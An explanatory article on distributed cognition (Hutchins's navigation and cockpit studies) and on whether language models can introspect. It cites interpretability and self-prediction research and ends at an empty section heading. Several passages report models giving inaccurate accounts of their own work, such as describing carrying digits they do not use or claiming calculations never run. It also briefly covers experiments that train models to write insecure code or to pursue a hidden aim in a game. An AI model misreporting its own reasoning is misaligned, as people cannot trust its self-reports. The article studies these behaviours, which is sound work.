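# Distributed cognition and scalable introspection in AI systems: what the terms mean and how they have been studied

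## What the terms mean

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people, tools and records can do some kinds of thinking that no single mind in it does alone. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the idea from fieldwork on a ship's bridge and in aircraft cockpits. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, introspection is a system's ability to report its own internal states or learned tendencies because it has access to them, and not because it guesses well. Work on machine introspection is mostly a few years old and concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both ideas bear on how much anyone can learn about what an AI system is doing by asking it.

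In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But when they traced the computation inside the model, they found parallel pathways. One pathway combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the final digits, matching a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The two methods overlap a little, since both rely on a memorized table of one-digit sums, but the researchers found no step that corresponds to carrying the 1.

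The model's answer about carrying is a self-report, which is any statement a model makes about its own states, reasons or tendencies, whether or not it is true. Introspection is a self-report that is accurate because it depends on the state it describes. The answer about carrying looks more like confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own states that has no basis in them. If engineers rebuilt the model so that it did carry digits, it would probably give the same explanation word for word. That explanation would be true only by coincidence, so it still wouldn't be introspection. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests why a model's explanation can differ from its method. The model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn arithmetic itself without such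 hints and develops its own strategies, so nothing in the process obviously ties its explanations to how it adds.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a bank of simple units or "neurons" that processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which carries them to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The temperature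 setting controls how random the pick is.

A model's activations, or hidden states, are the numbers that its layers compute, and they exist only while the model processes a text. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. There are therefore two kinds of introspection. State introspection is a report of what is happening inside the model now, and trait introspection is a report of lasting tendencies that the model acquired in training.

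Activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically serves many unrelated functions, so researchers look for features. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept a person can understand. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe features as directions in the space of a model's activations.

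If a concept is a direction, a probe can detect it. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used probes on short first-person sentences, where telling a crying baby "I loved her" counts as acceptable and telling her "I hated her" counts as a wrong. Each probe learns a line dividing the activations for acceptable sentences from those for wrongs. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

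Researchers can also change a model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for text in capitals by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capitals. Adding this vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer during another conversation introduces the concept without mentioning it in the text. The technique is called concept injection when the experimenter then asks the model whether it notices anything. It is useful because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance, which is almost never the case when a model talks about itself unprompted.

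Two further techniques change or add to a model's weights, so they mainly affect traits. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as cautious choices, until its behaviour shifts. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to shift behaviour in a similar way while leaving the original weights unchanged. Engineers can attach it, remove it or train a new one with modest resources. With either technique, an experimenter can train a tendency into the model and then ask the model to describe it.

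The trace of the addition calls for caution because Lindsey and colleagues made it in a replacement network, whose 30 million features imitate the model's MLP neurons imperfectly. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To test the trace, they altered features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as predicted. The final-digit pathway held up well in an unexpected setting. The "6 plus 9" feature also became active when the model had to complete a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

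*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also provides support, using a different model and method. It reports the same types of addition feature in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, over a set of 10,000 sums and without a replacement network. The pathways are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one company's tools. There is less evidence about the explanation, only a single exchange and a few related cases. In one of these, Claude claimed to have run a calculation for the cosine of a large number, but Anthropic's tools revealed no sign of it.

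### What people report about their own choices

People, too, give explanations for their choices that do not match the causes. The standard reference is the review *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which proposed that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and answer questions about them using ready-made theories of what usually causes what. In the best-known study, shoppers judged identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. They attributed their choice to the quality of the fabric and denied that position could have mattered when the experimenters asked.

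A word-association study that compared participants with outside observers supports the argument more strongly than the stocking study does. Participants learned lists of words that made certain later answers more likely, then guessed which lists had influenced them. The observers guessed too, and both groups did badly. The observers' guesses bore no relation to the real effects but agreed closely with the participants' guesses. Both groups seem to have relied on the same common-sense theory, and taking part seems to have given the participants no advantage.

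The review has had critics from early on. In one of its examples, people who took a placebo they had been led to think caused palpitations tolerated about four times as much electric shock as others, yet only three of twelve connected this with the pill. Nisbett and Wilson took the three-of-twelve figure from unpublished data. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their survey of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. It also argues that agreement between observers and participants does not by itself prove that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes, since the two groups could reach the same answer by different routes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper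 might be right about what she thought of the fabric even if she is wrong about why she chose it.

Choice-blindness experiments avoid part of this difficulty, because the experimenter knows what the participant chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had people pick the more attractive of two faces, then covertly showed them the face they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, did the same with jam and tea, switching the contents of the containers before people sampled them again and explained their choice. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the pairs were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or the smells of mango and Pernod.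 Their explanations fit the item they were given, though their preference had not changed. A minority did notice, so the link between choice and report was weak rather than absent.

### Five definitions of machine introspection

Most researchers who study introspection in machines agree that an introspective report must be accurate and that the state it describes must have helped produce it. They disagree about what else to require.

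The "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) requires only that a self-report accurately describe an internal state or mechanism and that a causal process link the two. Comșa and Shanahan illustrate it with Google's Gemini models. Asked for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They attribute this account to mimicry of human writers. In another trial, they set the temperature low, told the model that it had such a setting and asked whether it was high or low. The model answered that it was relatively low, because its recent responses had been consistent and accurate. At a high temperature, the model responded to the same question with a garbled denial that the setting existed. Comșa and Shanahan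 count a correct inference about temperature as a minimal case of introspection. Others disagree, because an outsider could draw the same conclusion from the same responses.

Their approach resembles that of the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023), who in *What forms could introspective systems take?* define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour at the time. They deliberately include people who infer their own mental states using the same rules of thumb they apply to others. The definition excludes a neuroscientist who studies scans of her own brain, since the scans would not normally reach her in time to guide what she does.

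Lindsey sets four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. Grounding means that the model's description of its state would change if the state were different. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting its own architecture. Internality rules out reports that the model could infer from its earlier output, such as noticing after several sentences that it keeps returning to one topic. Under this criterion, the temperature case no longer qualifies as introspection.

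The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. In that case, the model does not represent that it is thinking about love until the word appears. To meet the criterion, it must represent this fact before or while reporting it. Lindsey acknowledges that he does not demonstrate such representations directly. He looks for indirect signs by asking questions that require a further step, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought.

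As Singh and colleagues summarize the condition set by Song and colleagues (2025), a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than those of any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation. Philosophers call this privileged access. Singh and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient, and their version requires a report to depend on internal states beyond what the input text alone reveals. They add a second-order condition, that the report must come from an internal state about another internal state, arguing that one state can vary with another without being about it. They apply these conditions only to introspection in a strong sense, and acknowledge that the researchers they criticize define their own targets more modestly.

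In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2024) wants models that can explain their workings to ordinary users. Li calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency". Self-consistency means that the model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour or its internal mechanisms. The consistency is causal if changing the behaviour changes the description, and training the model to describe itself differently changes the behaviour. Li grants that enforcing this for every kind of intervention may be impossible. Privileged access means that the model explains itself better than another model would, even if the other model had the same resources for training and use and could see the first model's inputs and outputs.

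| Definition | Must the report depend on the state? | May the model infer the state from its own output? | Must it do better than an outsider? | Must there be a second-order representation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lindsey | Yes | No | No explicit comparison | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Only as far as the advantage implies it | Only if an outsider could not do as well | Yes, at equal or lower computational cost | No |
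| Singh and colleagues | Yes, beyond what the input reveals | No separate rule | Yes, in that the input alone must not suffice | Yes |
| Li | Yes, and behaviour must also follow the report | Only if an outsider could not do as well | Yes, with equal resources | No |

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A model compares two hotels, recommends one in a short paragraph, and then reports that the quiet street influenced its choice most. Researchers confirm this by changing one detail of the hotels at a time.

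For Comșa and Shanahan, the model's statement that it chose the hotel for its quiet street is introspective if the street's influence on the choice caused the statement by some route. The model could even reread its own praise of the street and infer the reason from that. Lindsey would not count this as introspection. The model would have to give the same reason if it had only named a hotel, and a different reason if researchers changed its activations to make price decisive. It would also need to have represented internally that quiet was influencing the choice before stating it.

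Song and colleagues would give another model the hotel descriptions and the recommendation, and ask it what had weighed most. If that model named the quiet street as reliably with no more computation, the statement would fail their test, even if the causal link were sound. Singh and colleagues would check whether the answer could be inferred from the hotel descriptions alone. Even if it could not, the statement would still fail their test if the weight on quiet had directly made the model more likely to say "quiet", without an intermediate state that represented the weighing. Li would also compare the model with an outsider, and would then train the model to say that price weighs most. On her definition, the model's later choices should then shift towards the cheaper hotel.

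The same true sentence can therefore meet one definition of introspection and fail the other four, and a reader can't tell from its wording which one it meets. Two research groups may agree on every measurement even if one reports that models introspect and the other reports that they do not.

### Three uses of "distributed"

The word "distributed" causes a similar confusion. In Hutchins's sense, cognitive work is distributed across people and their tools and records, and the researcher studies the whole system. This means choosing a unit of analysis, the thing treated as doing the thinking, which could be a brain, a model, a team, or a set of agents with their shared files. A crew and its instruments may then together have properties, such as a memory or a way of catching errors, that no crew member has alone.

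The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, used "distributed" to describe representation within a single network. They held that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit contributes to many concepts. Features are the modern form of this idea. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mixed roles of neurons partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. How far this goes is an open question, since the Llama study found that some individual neurons track recognizable parts of a sum, such as its final digit. In either case the unit of analysis is one model, so the two pathways behind 36+59 are distributed in the connectionist sense but are not evidence for or against Hutchins's view.

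Engineers also use "distributed" to describe multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one task and exchange messages or files. The work is distributed in that different instances do different parts of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes the effects and adapts what it does next. To build one, engineers wrap a model in a harness, which is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's prompts, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress.

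Some such systems may well be examples of distributed cognition in Hutchins's sense, but division of labour alone does not settle whether they are. Five copies of a model that answer the same question separately and then vote share very little, whereas one model that works for days with notes, tools and a human supervisor may depend on its surroundings much as a navigator depends on a chart. Telling whether a system qualifies requires tracing how information moves through all of it. A diagram of the agents or a study of one model's activations cannot replace this.

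### What "scalable introspection" could mean

"Scalable introspection" is not an established term, and it has at least three plausible readings, each of which calls for different evidence.

Scalable introspection could mean introspection that improves as models grow. Lindsey's results offer some support for this, since the most capable models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best. But he also found that the trends across models were complex and sensitive to the later stages of training. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants trained not to refuse did better. A low score may therefore reflect reluctance as much as inability, and a rising trend may reflect changes in training as much as growth in size. Li doubts that every kind of introspection will emerge with scale, and expects that tasks such as identifying which circuit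 produced an answer will need specific training.

That points to another reading, in which "scalable" describes the method: training for accurate self-report that people can apply to many large models with little effort. By contrast, tracing circuits by hand is slow. According to Anthropic, it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Li argues that a model which explains itself would avoid much of this labour, because it already has direct access to computations that an outside system must first learn to interpret. But she acknowledges a problem specific to this approach, which is that training a model to explain itself may change the model, so that the explanations it learned from are no longer correct. Someone then has to generate new ones, and producing reliable answers to train on could become the new bottleneck.

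The phrase could also refer to self-report by a system of many agents. This is the least developed reading, and the definitions above are hard to apply to it because they all assume that a single model is introspecting. Each agent in a group might describe its own state correctly even if none could explain how the group reached its decision. Under Lindsey's internality criterion, a report that a single agent infers from the messages it has sent does not count as introspection, because those messages are output. For the group, however, the same messages are internal, so an agent that reads the log and summarizes how the group reached its decision may be doing the closest thing to introspection that a group can do.

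## A ship's bridge and a cockpit: the first studies of distributed cognition

In November 1980, Edwin Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship to study the crew who ran its steam engines. He spent most of a day on the navigation bridge as the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle, and that day led to *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), the book that set out the case for distributed cognition. Its main example is working out a ship's position, a job with a clear right answer.

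On the open sea, one person usually does this alone. When a ship enters or leaves port, the work can be too much for one person, and a team takes over.

### One position fix

The team usually repeats the same cycle every three minutes. Two bearing takers stand on opposite sides of the ship, each with a telescopic sight called an alidade. The alidade shows a landmark against a compass scale, which a gyrocompass keeps aligned with true north. On a signal, the bearing takers read the bearings of three landmarks the team chose beforehand. A bearing is the direction from the ship to the landmark, in degrees clockwise from north.

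The bearing takers report the bearings over an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes them in a log and repeats them aloud to the plotter, who works at the chart. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a long movable arm, and lays it on the chart so that the arm runs through the symbol for the landmark. A pencil line along the arm gives a line of position, and the ship must be somewhere on it. Two crossing lines are enough to fix the ship's position, but the plotter draws a third as a check. The three lines almost always form a triangle, which is small if the fix is good and large if there is an error somewhere.

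Each step moves the same information into a new medium. A direction in the world becomes a reading on a scale, then three spoken digits, then written digits, then the angle of the hoey's arm, and finally a pencil line. Hutchins regards this movement of representations between media as the computation. Each person does a fairly simple task, such as reading a scale or lining up an edge, and nobody has to do trigonometry because the chart and the hoey let the crew solve the problem by drawing. Looking back on this work in *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) distinguish the thinking a person needs to handle a tool from the computation the person performs by handling it.

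The arrangement also affects how well the team catches mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that the navigation teams they observed made errors at a surprisingly high rate but detected and corrected almost all of them themselves. The triangle is one reason. Another is that sailors start as bearing takers and move on to recording and plotting as they gain experience, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anyone planned this overlap.

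### When the gyrocompass failed

On one of the ships Hutchins studied, the main gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering a narrow channel. The bearing takers could no longer read true bearings. They could only measure relative bearings, which are angles clockwise from the ship's bow, and the team had to convert these using the magnetic compass. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, gives the correct formula:

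true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on where the ship is. Deviation is the error that the ship's own metal causes in the compass, and it changes with the ship's heading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compass heading is 070°, deviation is 3° and variation is 14°, with both corrections to the east and therefore positive. A landmark with a relative bearing of 055° then has a true bearing of 70 + 3 + 14 + 55 = 142°. If a sum exceeds 360°, the navigator subtracts 360°. For three landmarks, the results are:

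| Relative bearing | True bearing | Result without deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 055° | 142° | 139° |
| 170° | 257° | 254° |
| 300° | 027° | 024° |

Leaving out deviation makes every bearing in this example 3° too small. The line plotted from a landmark two nautical miles away will then miss the ship by nearly 200 metres, which matters in a narrow channel.

The crew made this mistake. They tried different ways of doing the sum for 38 lines of position before the plotter, trying to account for a triangle that was far too large, discovered that deviation was missing. According to Hutchins, the plotter laid the hoey along one line and turned it slightly clockwise, which would have made the triangle smaller, and did the same with a second line. He then started to set the third bearing, 120°, on the hoey's scale. Turning the arm clockwise also moves it towards larger numbers, so he could see that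 all three bearings needed to be slightly larger. A misread landmark would have affected only one line, so an error of the same kind in all three suggested that something was missing from the sum.

In the 1995 book, Hutchins analysed the episode as a series of calculations and, as he later acknowledged, failed to explain the discovery. His later account, which draws on video of the plotter's hands, is more convincing because it explains why the idea came when it did. But the last step, from "all three should be larger" to "we forgot deviation", is still Hutchins's inference, since the video shows only the plotter's movements.

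The crew also had to decide who would do which part of the arithmetic. Adding four numbers for each of three landmarks takes nine additions. But compass heading, deviation and variation are the same for all three landmarks if the bearing takers sight them at the same moment, so the crew can add these once to get the ship's true heading, 087° in the example, and then add each relative bearing to it. This takes only five additions, which two people can share.

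In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes how the team, after a rather chaotic search, settled into a stable way of working that looked like something a good designer might have produced. He attributes some of the changes to conscious reflection, but argues that the division of mental work mostly came about without it, as each person adjusted to what seemed to be needed at the time. For example, a sailor who already has a partial sum might call it out because a colleague is waiting, and the colleague might then stop working it out separately. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did, and that the members may have learned it only once it was in place.

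This is a strong conclusion to draw from one incident. Recordings capture what people said and did, and a sailor could have noticed the new pattern without mentioning it. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that nobody needed to plan the arrangement. Of the two discoveries, only the division of labour may be a solution that the crew used before anyone could describe it. One man made the other discovery when he noticed the missing deviation, and he could presumably have told the others what was wrong as soon as he saw it.

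### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Hutchins moved on to airliners in the late 1980s. He flew as an observer on more than 100 flights and trained on several types of jet. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, also published in 1995, examines a routine part of every landing in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

As the aircraft slows down, the crew must extend panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, to keep it in the air. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The aircraft may stall if the crew extend the panels too late, and the air puts too much load on the panels if they are extended too early. The crew also need a target speed for landing.

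About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still little to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument and opens a booklet of cards to the one for the nearest weight. The card for 122,000 pounds lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with full flaps. The pilot props the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then slide small plastic markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials to these speeds.

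From then on, neither pilot has to recall the numbers. As the needle approaches a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever. Before landing, each compares the bugs on both dials with the card. On the final approach, an orange pointer inside the dial marks the target speed. Its base is about 10 knots wide, so the pilot who is not flying can tell whether the speed is within 5 knots of the target by checking whether the needle touches the base. If it does not, this pilot calls out something like "five knots fast", so the pilot flying can keep looking at the runway. The designers had not foreseen this use of the base. An engineer who wrote the dial's specifications for two Boeing jets told Hutchins that they did not set its width.

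A speed bug replaces the task of remembering a number and reading a scale with the much easier task of seeing whether two things line up. Hutchins considers it a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people often do, because they do nothing to improve a pilot's memory. In his view, the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, remembers the speeds, meaning that it creates a representation, keeps it and later uses it to guide action. A correctly set bug is also less likely to lose the speed than a busy pilot is to forget it.

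Hutchins based this account on an airline's operations manual as well as his own observations, and he calls it somewhat stylized. It explains how the cockpit works when crews follow the procedure. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but he notes that this occasionally happens, sometimes with fatal results. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, accepts that studying the whole cockpit improved on studying individual pilots but argues that his description of the joint system is still inadequate.

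### The method behind both studies

Hollan and colleagues set out two principles that separate distributed cognition from traditional cognitive science. The first is that the unit of analysis should include everything that takes part in a cognitive process, whether or not it is all inside one head. The second is that a cognitive process may include passing messages and moving objects as well as manipulating symbols inside a mind. They present distributed cognition as a way of looking at all cognition, including that of a person working alone.

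The principles lead them to look for three forms of distribution. Cognitive work can be spread across the members of a group, as it is among the navigators. It can depend on coordination between people and objects, as when the plotter uses the hoey. It can also be spread over time, so that earlier work makes later work easier. When pilots set the speed bugs during a quiet part of the flight, they save themselves work during a busy one.

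They recommend studying this through what they call cognitive ethnography, which combines long observation with interviews, training in the work itself and close analysis of video and audio recordings. The researcher follows events to learn how people use what they know. This can reveal habits that appear in no manual, such as pilots routinely leaving a test pattern on the weather radar to remind themselves that fuel is still moving between tanks. A larger unit of analysis also has a practical advantage, because researchers can see much of what happens inside a cockpit but have to infer what happens inside a person's head.

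The airspeed dial shows what the method can add. When manufacturers introduced digital cockpits, they replaced the round dial with a moving strip of numbers. But pilots had rarely thought of their speed as a number and had relied on the needle's position among the bugs. Hollan and colleagues report that the new displays removed this cue by accident, and that the designers of the later Boeing 737-700 went back to a digital copy of the old dial. The researchers admit that observation often cannot settle why something works, and they propose experiments to find out, such as tracking pilots' eye movements.

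### The extended mind and two objections

Readers often confuse distributed cognition with the extended mind, an idea that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in their 1998 essay "The Extended Mind". Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, much as another visitor would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook is always at hand and Otto trusts it without question, its contents are among his beliefs. They count a process outside the head as cognitive if people would readily call it cognitive had it happened inside the head.

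Clark and Chalmers ask how far one person's mind extends, whereas Hutchins starts with a task and asks what system carries it out. The log on the ship's bridge can be part of the navigation system without being part of anyone's mind, and the system can keep working after every sailor in it has been replaced. A reader can therefore accept Hutchins's account of the bridge and still deny that any of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook.

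The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the extended mind, and much of their criticism applies to Hutchins too. In their 2008 book *The Bounds of Cognition*, they argue that its defenders mistake things coupled to a cognitive process for parts of that process. In an air conditioner, refrigerant evaporates inside a coil connected to a compressor and ducts, but the evaporation does not spread into them. Similarly, a pilot's thinking may depend on a speed card at every step without any of it taking place in the card.

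Adams and Aizawa also propose a test for what counts as cognitive. They argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the figure 128 on a card means a speed only because people have agreed to read it that way. Human memory also has characteristic patterns that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

Clark has replied that a single neuron does not think but can be part of a system that does. Hutchins could reply similarly, since he never claims that a speed card thinks. He also agrees that the cockpit's memory is unlike a pilot's, and this difference is much of what he wants to explain. But Adams and Aizawa can accept that people and tools form one system and still deny that cognition occurs throughout it. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to define cognition by what a process achieves or by the kind of mechanism behind it,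 and the studies of the ship and the cockpit cannot settle that. The evidence about the airspeed display is valid under either definition because it concerns how pilots and instruments work together.

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted distributed cognition, but argued in his 2007 paper *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* that a system of people and instruments can carry out a cognitive task without itself knowing anything, having a mind or being conscious. On this view, the whole navigation team produces the fix, but only the plotter and the officers know where the ship is.

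Hutchins's definition of memory fits this position quite well. A cockpit can store speeds and use them later without knowing anything. His claim that the navigation team's organization "discovered" its division of labour fits less well, since discovering something normally means coming to know it. Giere's distinction suggests a more cautious description, in which a useful pattern formed among the crew and people discovered it afterwards. This description keeps every claim the recordings support without attributing knowledge to an organization.

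### What the crew could have reported

The two cases complicate the question of self-report. Suppose someone had asked each member of the navigation team, just after the new division of labour formed, how the team was now working out its bearings. Each could probably have described their own part correctly. But if Hutchins is right, none could have described the whole arrangement, even though they were using it successfully, so their reports could all have been accurate without answering the question.

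Even the individual reports would have been narrow, because what each person could report depended on what their job required them to think about. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often worked like "meter readers", passing on three digits without thinking about the direction they stood for. They therefore missed mistakes they could have caught by picturing the landmark's direction. The plotter had to turn the digits back into directions, and so was better placed to notice errors.

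Once the sailors had learned the new arrangement, they could have described it accurately and perhaps explained why it was efficient. But if they had said they adopted it because it was efficient, they would have been wrong, since its efficiency played no part in how it arose. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake when they said they had chosen an item for its fabric, although their choice depended on its position.

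A system's members can still sometimes describe what it does. Some ships assign an experienced navigator as an evaluator, who watches the team's calculations without taking part in them. An evaluator might well have noticed the new division of labour before the people doing the calculations did, but would have learned about it by watching and listening to them, as Hutchins did with his recordings.

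## Models that predict their own choices and report their own preferences

Researchers can test whether a language model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider that has learned from thousands of examples of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Looking Inward* with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

### Predicting an answer before giving it

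In each question, the researchers described a prompt to the model and asked about the answer it would give. If the prompt was to continue the list "sheep, lion, cow", they might ask for the second letter of the next animal. In other questions, they asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Asking for the whole answer would have been too easy, because the model could have ignored the hypothetical and responded to the prompt. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then gave it the prompt alone, in a separate conversation, and compared its answer with its prediction.

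Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six sets of prompts not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. It predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy, whereas Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so greater ability cannot explain Llama's lead. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. When the researchers swapped the roles, Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting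 itself was less than one percentage point.

The models' predictions also reflected how often they would give different answers to a prompt, although their training examples gave only the most likely one. Suppose a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. When predicting the second letter of its answer, it should then say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On questions like this, Llama's predictions of itself were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 for cross-prediction. Llama had no clear advantage of this kind for some other properties, such as which side of an ethical choice it would take.

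Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour to test whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples included no hypothetical questions, and training on them also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, the model's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The predictions had therefore shifted with the behaviour, as they should if they are grounded in it, although most were still wrong. With more than 1,000 examples, models began to lose the ability to predict themselves.

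The effect disappeared on harder tasks. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be favourable. They could predict fairly well whether they would abandon an answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", but another model could too. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve results on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their situation. These models are now at least two years old, so newer ones might do better.

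### Running the computation instead of observing it

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation, which would explain much of this pattern. Suppose a model is given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the next word. It might first compute the word it would have written, "Fuji", in its early layers, and then pick out the "u" in later ones. Similarly, a person asked what they would order at a restaurant can imagine reading the menu and see which dish they choose, without learning why they chose it.

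Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders, because GPT-4o, for example, cannot run Llama's computation. It also explains why a model's predictions change when its behaviour does, since the simulation uses the changed weights. The failures on long responses fit too, because a model cannot easily work out a whole film review before writing its first word. But a model can simulate itself without monitoring anything. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but deny that it meets their second-order condition.

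The advantage might also arise without introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in the patterns they learn most readily. Llama-like answers might be easier for Llama to learn for that reason alone. Comparing the models in both directions rules out a difference in general ability, but not these other differences.

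Even if self-simulation is the right explanation, it has little practical use on these tasks. Anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a short prompt can just give it the prompt. A self-report would be more useful if it revealed a general tendency or the reasons behind a choice.

### Tendencies that the training examples never name

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) studied general tendencies by fine-tuning models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asking the models about themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models from Google and Alibaba.

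In one experiment, the examples show the model taking risky bets, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. In another, they show it writing code with security flaws. In a third, the model plays a game in which it must get another player to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it or revealing the aim. Afterwards, the researchers ask the model questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or have it pick its target word from a list.

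Bozoukov and colleagues trained models using the smallest possible kind of adapter, attached to a single layer. They report that all the answers in the risk experiment reflected what the model had learned, as did 85% in the code experiment and 56% to 66% in the word game. Replacing the adapter with a single vector added to the model's activations hardly changed the results in most cases. When they used a vector from the risk experiment on questions about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. The models seem to have learned separate self-descriptions rather than a general ability to describe themselves.

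The result with a single vector suggests a simple explanation for the risk experiment. The vector may make everything connected with risk more likely, including choosing the risky bet and saying "risk" when asked about preferences. The model's answer would then be correct without using any knowledge of its own tendencies. Lindsey's example of stimulating neurons until a model says "love" raises the same problem.

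### Why random preferences are hard to guess

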